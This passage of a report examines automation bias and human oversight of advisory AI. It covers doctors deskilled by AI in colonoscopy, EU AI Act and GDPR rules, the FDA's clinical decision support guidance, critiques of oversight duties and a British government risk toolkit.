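| AI on, but an update makes it mark only 800 | 60 | 90 |
| AI off | 300 | 450 |

In the first row, the AI is as accurate as before, with *e* still at 10%, but *r* has risen from 30% to 45% and the doctor misses 50% more polyps. A hospital that tested only the software would see no change. The example probably underestimates how many polyps the doctor would miss, because those the AI misses may be harder to see, and the lack of a box may make her search less, as seems to happen with mammograms.

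### When a lost skill matters little

The same table supports the opposite view. A deskilled doctor with AI misses 45 polyps, while a fully skilled doctor without it misses 300. The AI would have to be switched off for more than 63% of the polyps before the deskilled doctor missed more overall than if she had never used it.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, similarly says that the stethoscope made older ways of examining the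 heart and lungs obsolete.

This argument is sound if the tool is nearly always available, or if the work can wait when it isn't. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without AI. A clinic can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy for a few days, but an emergency department can't postpone treating its patients.

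The person and the tool together must also do better than the person used to do alone, on the cases that matter. For colonoscopy this is still uncertain. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial where detection was already high, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate, and the extra adenomas were mostly tiny. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and suggests that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths. However, patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so those in the rooms without AI may have had more cancer to begin with.

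In contrast, a conference report described by HMP Global Learning Network found that cancer appeared between six and 36 months after 0.11% of colonoscopies in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. This evidence is also observational, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, found no randomised trial showing that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

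Finally, someone must be able to notice if the tool gets worse. In Rosenbluth's article, Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, replies to Wachter that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance, unlike that of earlier technology, changes as the world around it does. This supervision doesn't require every doctor to keep the full skill. A hospital could rely on regular tests like those Clauser recommends for mammography software, as long as the people who establish the correct answers can do so without the AI.

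### Keeping and measuring unaided skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation. The Polish study suggests this may not be enough. After AI was introduced, its doctors still worked without it in 47% of their procedures, and detection fell in those procedures. Doctors usually don't find out when they miss a polyp, so unaided work gives them practice without feedback.

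Working unaided can also cause more missed polyps than it prevents. In the example above, if working unaided for 5% of the polyps is enough to keep the doctor's skill at 70%, she misses 44 polyps in 1,000, compared with 45 if she always uses the AI and her skill declines. If she has to work unaided for 10%, she misses 57. Practising on recorded videos with known polyps would avoid missing patients' polyps during practice and show her which ones she overlooked, though a video can't test how well she moves the camera.

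Clinics also need to measure unaided work separately, because good results with AI can conceal a decline. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the European endoscopy society's position that detection rates should be monitored before, during and after the introduction of AI. This position is based on expert opinion, as there were no prospective studies. Individual doctors do too few procedures to make such monitoring easy. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from each period, and the Polish doctors averaged 42 each before the AI arrived. Monitoring is therefore realistic only for large clinics or groups of clinics that keep doing unaided procedures. In the American veterans' network, about three-quarters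 of the doctors surveyed used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. Clinics should also choose the unaided days in advance, since doctors might otherwise switch the AI off for the easy patients.

Designs that teach have the least supporting evidence. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better independent colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and confirms that trainees find more adenomas with AI. Its priority for further research is how trainees later perform without AI. Mori and colleagues want doctors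 to have basic competence before they use AI, but make no recommendation on when in training to introduce it.

One design worth testing would run the AI silently while a doctor performs a colonoscopy unaided, then show her any polyps she missed. This would give her feedback that ordinary unaided work lacks and give the clinic a record of her performance. For the patient's sake, the software would have to reveal missed polyps before the examination ended. But it could report only the polyps it had detected, and a doctor's unaided skill matters most for the ones it misses.

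## Laws and official guidance for AI that only advises

The European endoscopy society can only recommend that clinics monitor their doctors. Laws can make safeguards compulsory, but lawmakers first have to decide which systems need them. In both the European Union and the United States, the strictest rules often don't apply to software if a person still makes the real judgement. The test under the EU's AI Act is whether the software materially influences a decision. Under EU data protection law, it is whether a person takes part in the decision, and under American medical device law, it is whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation.

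None of these tests measures *r*, the share of wrong outputs that people follow. Only the data protection test depends on how often people follow the output, and it doesn't separate wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Which systems the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These fall into two groups, and many systems in both only advise. The first group consists of products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, as most diagnostic software does. The second consists of systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and some police work.

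Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists four purposes that can qualify a system for this exemption. The examples below come from the Act's preamble.

| Purpose of the system | Example |
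|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improving work that a person has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished document |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern |
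| Preparing for an assessment | Translating or indexing documents |

The second and third purposes cover software that starts only after a person has finished, so it can't anchor their first judgement. Preparatory work is riskier because it comes before the judgement. For example, someone who relies on a translation because they can't read the original may not notice that a sentence is wrong.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means using people's personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or performance at work. Most scoring tools therefore remain in the high-risk category even when a person makes the final decision.

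The company that provides the system is the first to judge whether it is exempt, which the law firm Freshfields calls self-declaration. The provider must document its reasoning, show it to regulators on request, and enter the system in an EU register. Amendments in 2026 kept the register but deleted the entry in which the provider summarised its grounds, so the public can generally still see which exemption a company claims but not its reasons for claiming it.

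The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) should make these judgements more consistent. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Under the draft, a provider can't use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk category if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. Freshfields adds that when several components work together, a component can stay outside the category only if it is genuinely separate and strictly procedural or preparatory.

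### Oversight and accuracy duties

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make
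- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. But someone can be aware of a bias and still be unable to resist it. For example, explaining omission errors to Skitka's students did not reduce the number they made.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but an employer decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per case.

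Regulators also still have no clear standard for judging when oversight is effective or when a person has recognised their own automation bias, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes. One could measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the share of right ones they reject, but the Act doesn't specifically require either figure.

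Article 14 requires a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 15 deals with *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider must state in the instructions how accurate it is and by what measure. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the figure itself, as it did in the tests of VioGén.

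### When the duties take effect

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
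| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were already on the market | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

The last row could matter more than the delay, because a company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. AI products change often, so the effect of this exemption will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

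The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 6(3), 14 and 15. But for medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify these cases. The oversight and accuracy rules may therefore not apply in full to AI that reads mammograms.

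National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a broad pause. But one duty that already applies has become weaker. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support staff knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The loss may be small, since 20 hours of training did not stop doctors in Pakistan from following planted errors.

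### A shortlist that a manager approves

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software scores their CVs, ranks them, and shows a manager the top ten. She reads all ten, removes anyone unsuitable, and approves the rest for interview.

The AI Act classifies software that ranks job candidates for a manager as high-risk, because Annex III includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Ranking people by how well they are likely to do the job is also profiling, so the provider can't claim an exemption on the grounds that the software only prepares for the manager's assessment. A program that only copied qualifications from CVs into a table would have a much better claim to an exemption.

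The manager could have every ability on Article 14's list and still miss the most serious errors. Suppose the software's top ten contains seven of the ten best applicants and three weaker ones. She can spot the weaker ones by reading their CVs, but she never sees the three strong applicants who were left out, so *r* for those errors is 100% however careful she is.

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company executive Tony Bader describes a gap between formal authority and real influence when a person approves an outcome after the AI has already ranked the options and set the default. He gives no data on how often this causes mistakes, but he recommends that companies record what a system ranked or filtered out as well as who approved the result.

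If the manager also read ten CVs chosen at random from the other 190, she would have only a 15% chance of finding any of the three missing applicants. Sampling CVs this way is much more useful for testing the software. Over 50 similar vacancies, the extra CVs would include about eight wrongly excluded people, which could be enough to show the employer that the ranking has a problem.

Accuracy is also hard to define here because nobody knows who the ten best applicants are. An employer finds out how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the people it rejects would have. A provider might therefore report how often its ranking matches recruiters' past choices, and a tool could do well on that measure by copying the recruiters' prejudices.

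### When a score is the decision

Some of the employer's legal obligations start in 2027, but data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

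European data protection authorities can treat a decision as "solely" automated even if a person gives it token approval. Their guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down after receiving it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there could be a gap in the law, because the agency would owe the woman no explanation if it had made no decision, and the lender might not know how the score worked.

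The court did not say how much influence counts as drawing strongly. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. Like the 95% figure for VioGén, this shows only how often people's decisions agreed with the system's output. But Article 22 doesn't require evidence of errors, because it protects people from having a machine decide their case, even correctly.

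In the recruitment example, the 190 applicants below the cut-off have the strongest claim, because nobody looked at their applications. The employer would need one of the exceptions. It could argue that automated filtering is necessary when thousands of people apply, but a person can read 200 CVs. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are needed for a contract even if a person could have made them, which would weaken this objection.)

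The ranking may count as the decision for the top ten applicants too if the manager approves nearly every list unread. If she reads the CVs and regularly changes the list, a person is taking part in the decision. The SCHUFA case involved a score from another company, so it is a closer match for a vendor's ranking than for one the employer produces itself.

An employer might respond by having the manager click through all 190 rejections without exercising any judgement. A rejected applicant would find it hard to prove that this had happened.

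### Clinical software in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American law, exempts some software from medical device rules on the assumption that a doctor can check its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the exemption. The FDA's guidance is final but not legally binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from earlier that month.

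To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

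AI that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video fails the first condition, so it is a medical device even though it only advises. A program that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes may be exempt. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some kinds. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the new guidance still deals only with tools for professionals. The guidance therefore adds little about the chatbots used by people least able to check an answer.

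For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as missing test results.

Automation bias is one of the FDA's reasons for limiting the exemption. The agency describes commission and omission errors, and argues that the bias gets worse in an emergency because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. For example, a program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours remains subject to device rules, but the FDA does not intend to enforce them against a program that uses routine information to estimate a patient's risk of future heart problems. Covington notes that the agency has not defined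 where "time-critical" begins.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed more wrong advice when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses than when it gave one, so a single answer doesn't necessarily cause more over-reliance than a list.

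A bigger weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the software allows doctors to do, not what they do. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Romeo and Conti thought that having users put effort into verifying the advice was more promising.

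The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the condition, but it does not ask them to measure how many of the software's mistakes doctors catch. Software can therefore be exempt from a regulatory review that might have found it inaccurate, on the assumption that doctors will check its advice.

### Ben Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Yiling Chen, made this criticism more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasised that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required the person's involvement to be meaningful.

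Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. Requiring oversight then does harm by making a flawed tool look safe. A government can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, because an official will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

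Defenders of oversight can reply that some people do catch errors, as the Swedish radiologists and the judge in Wisconsin did. In another study of American bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better. Abolishing the duty might also leave the same tools in use with nobody checking them. A person with authority to change a decision can also correct a mistake after a rejected applicant complains, even if the reviewer would never have found it alone.

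This is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee AI, but it doesn't show that a particular reviewer can. The Swedish radiologists were specialists who got regular feedback, whereas the five lawyers in Kansas signed without checking. Under a general duty to provide oversight, both arrangements count as safeguards, so regulators need evidence to tell them apart.

Green's proposal would require that evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this shift from individual to institutional oversight promising.

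An employer could test the oversight of its shortlists in a similar way. Experienced recruiters would first agree on the strongest applicants in a set of old applications. The employer would then move some of them below the cut-off, move weaker ones above it, and ask managers to review the lists. It would record how many of these planted errors the managers corrected and how many correct placements they changed. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the review is useful or a formality. Managers who saw only the top ten would restore none of the strong applicants moved off the list, and the employer would find this out before any real applicant missed an interview because of it.

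Such a test would probably overstate how well the managers perform, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested. The proposal would also do harm if it delayed a tool that would improve decisions. A tired manager who reads 200 CVs alone also makes mistakes, and nobody requires her to show that her decisions are accurate. The test should therefore include managers working without the software, so the employer can choose the better arrangement even if neither is very good.

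### A British toolkit for organisations

Organisations can set up controls even when no law requires them to. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) comes from the British government team that built Assist, a generative AI tool for communications staff in more than 200 government organisations. In one of its invented examples, a manager, Sarah, must check an AI's scores for job applicants before she chooses whom to interview. She changes none of the scores because each comes with a short rationale that sounds plausible. She also assumes that her employer wouldn't have provided an unreliable tool.

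The toolkit has teams look for six kinds of risk:

- staff using inaccurate or mediocre output
- staff using the tool for tasks it does badly
- harmful reactions from staff or the public
- disruption to the way people work
- breaches of ethical or legal standards
- loss of human contact and over-reliance on technology.

The team ranks the risks by likelihood and severity, chooses ways to reduce the main ones, and assigns someone to watch each category. For Assist, staff listed more than 100 possible risks, narrowed them to 33, and now meet for 45 minutes every two weeks to review them.

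Teams are supposed to monitor how well the tool performs, how it affects the quality of work, and whether some groups of staff use it less than others. The toolkit also recommends regularly comparing AI-assisted decisions with decisions people make alone, which could reveal over-reliance if someone also checked which decisions were right. Its examples from Assist include login rates and survey questions about use and attitudes, but neither can show how often staff pass on the tool's mistakes.

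According to the toolkit, a human check works only if the reviewer has relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the output. These requirements are more specific than Article 14 and would help a busy police officer or a junior lawyer. They would not be enough for the manager who sees only the AI's top ten, because she also needs evidence other than what the AI selected for her.

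The Assist team writes that it tested its measures and changed them as it learned, but the toolkit contains no results. The toolkit doesn't report how many errors staff caught before or after a measure was introduced, or compare teams that had the measure with teams that did not. The team identified the risks through thought experiments, samples of early prompts and discussions with experts. These are reasonable ways to find possible problems, but they can't establish that the measures reduce them.

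The toolkit also misreports the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, stating that 90% of human overrides introduced more bias. The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the figure does not measure bias. This finding is a reason to identify the reviewers who are good at overruling the AI and give them the job, whereas an organisation that believed the toolkit's version would have reason to discourage all overrides.
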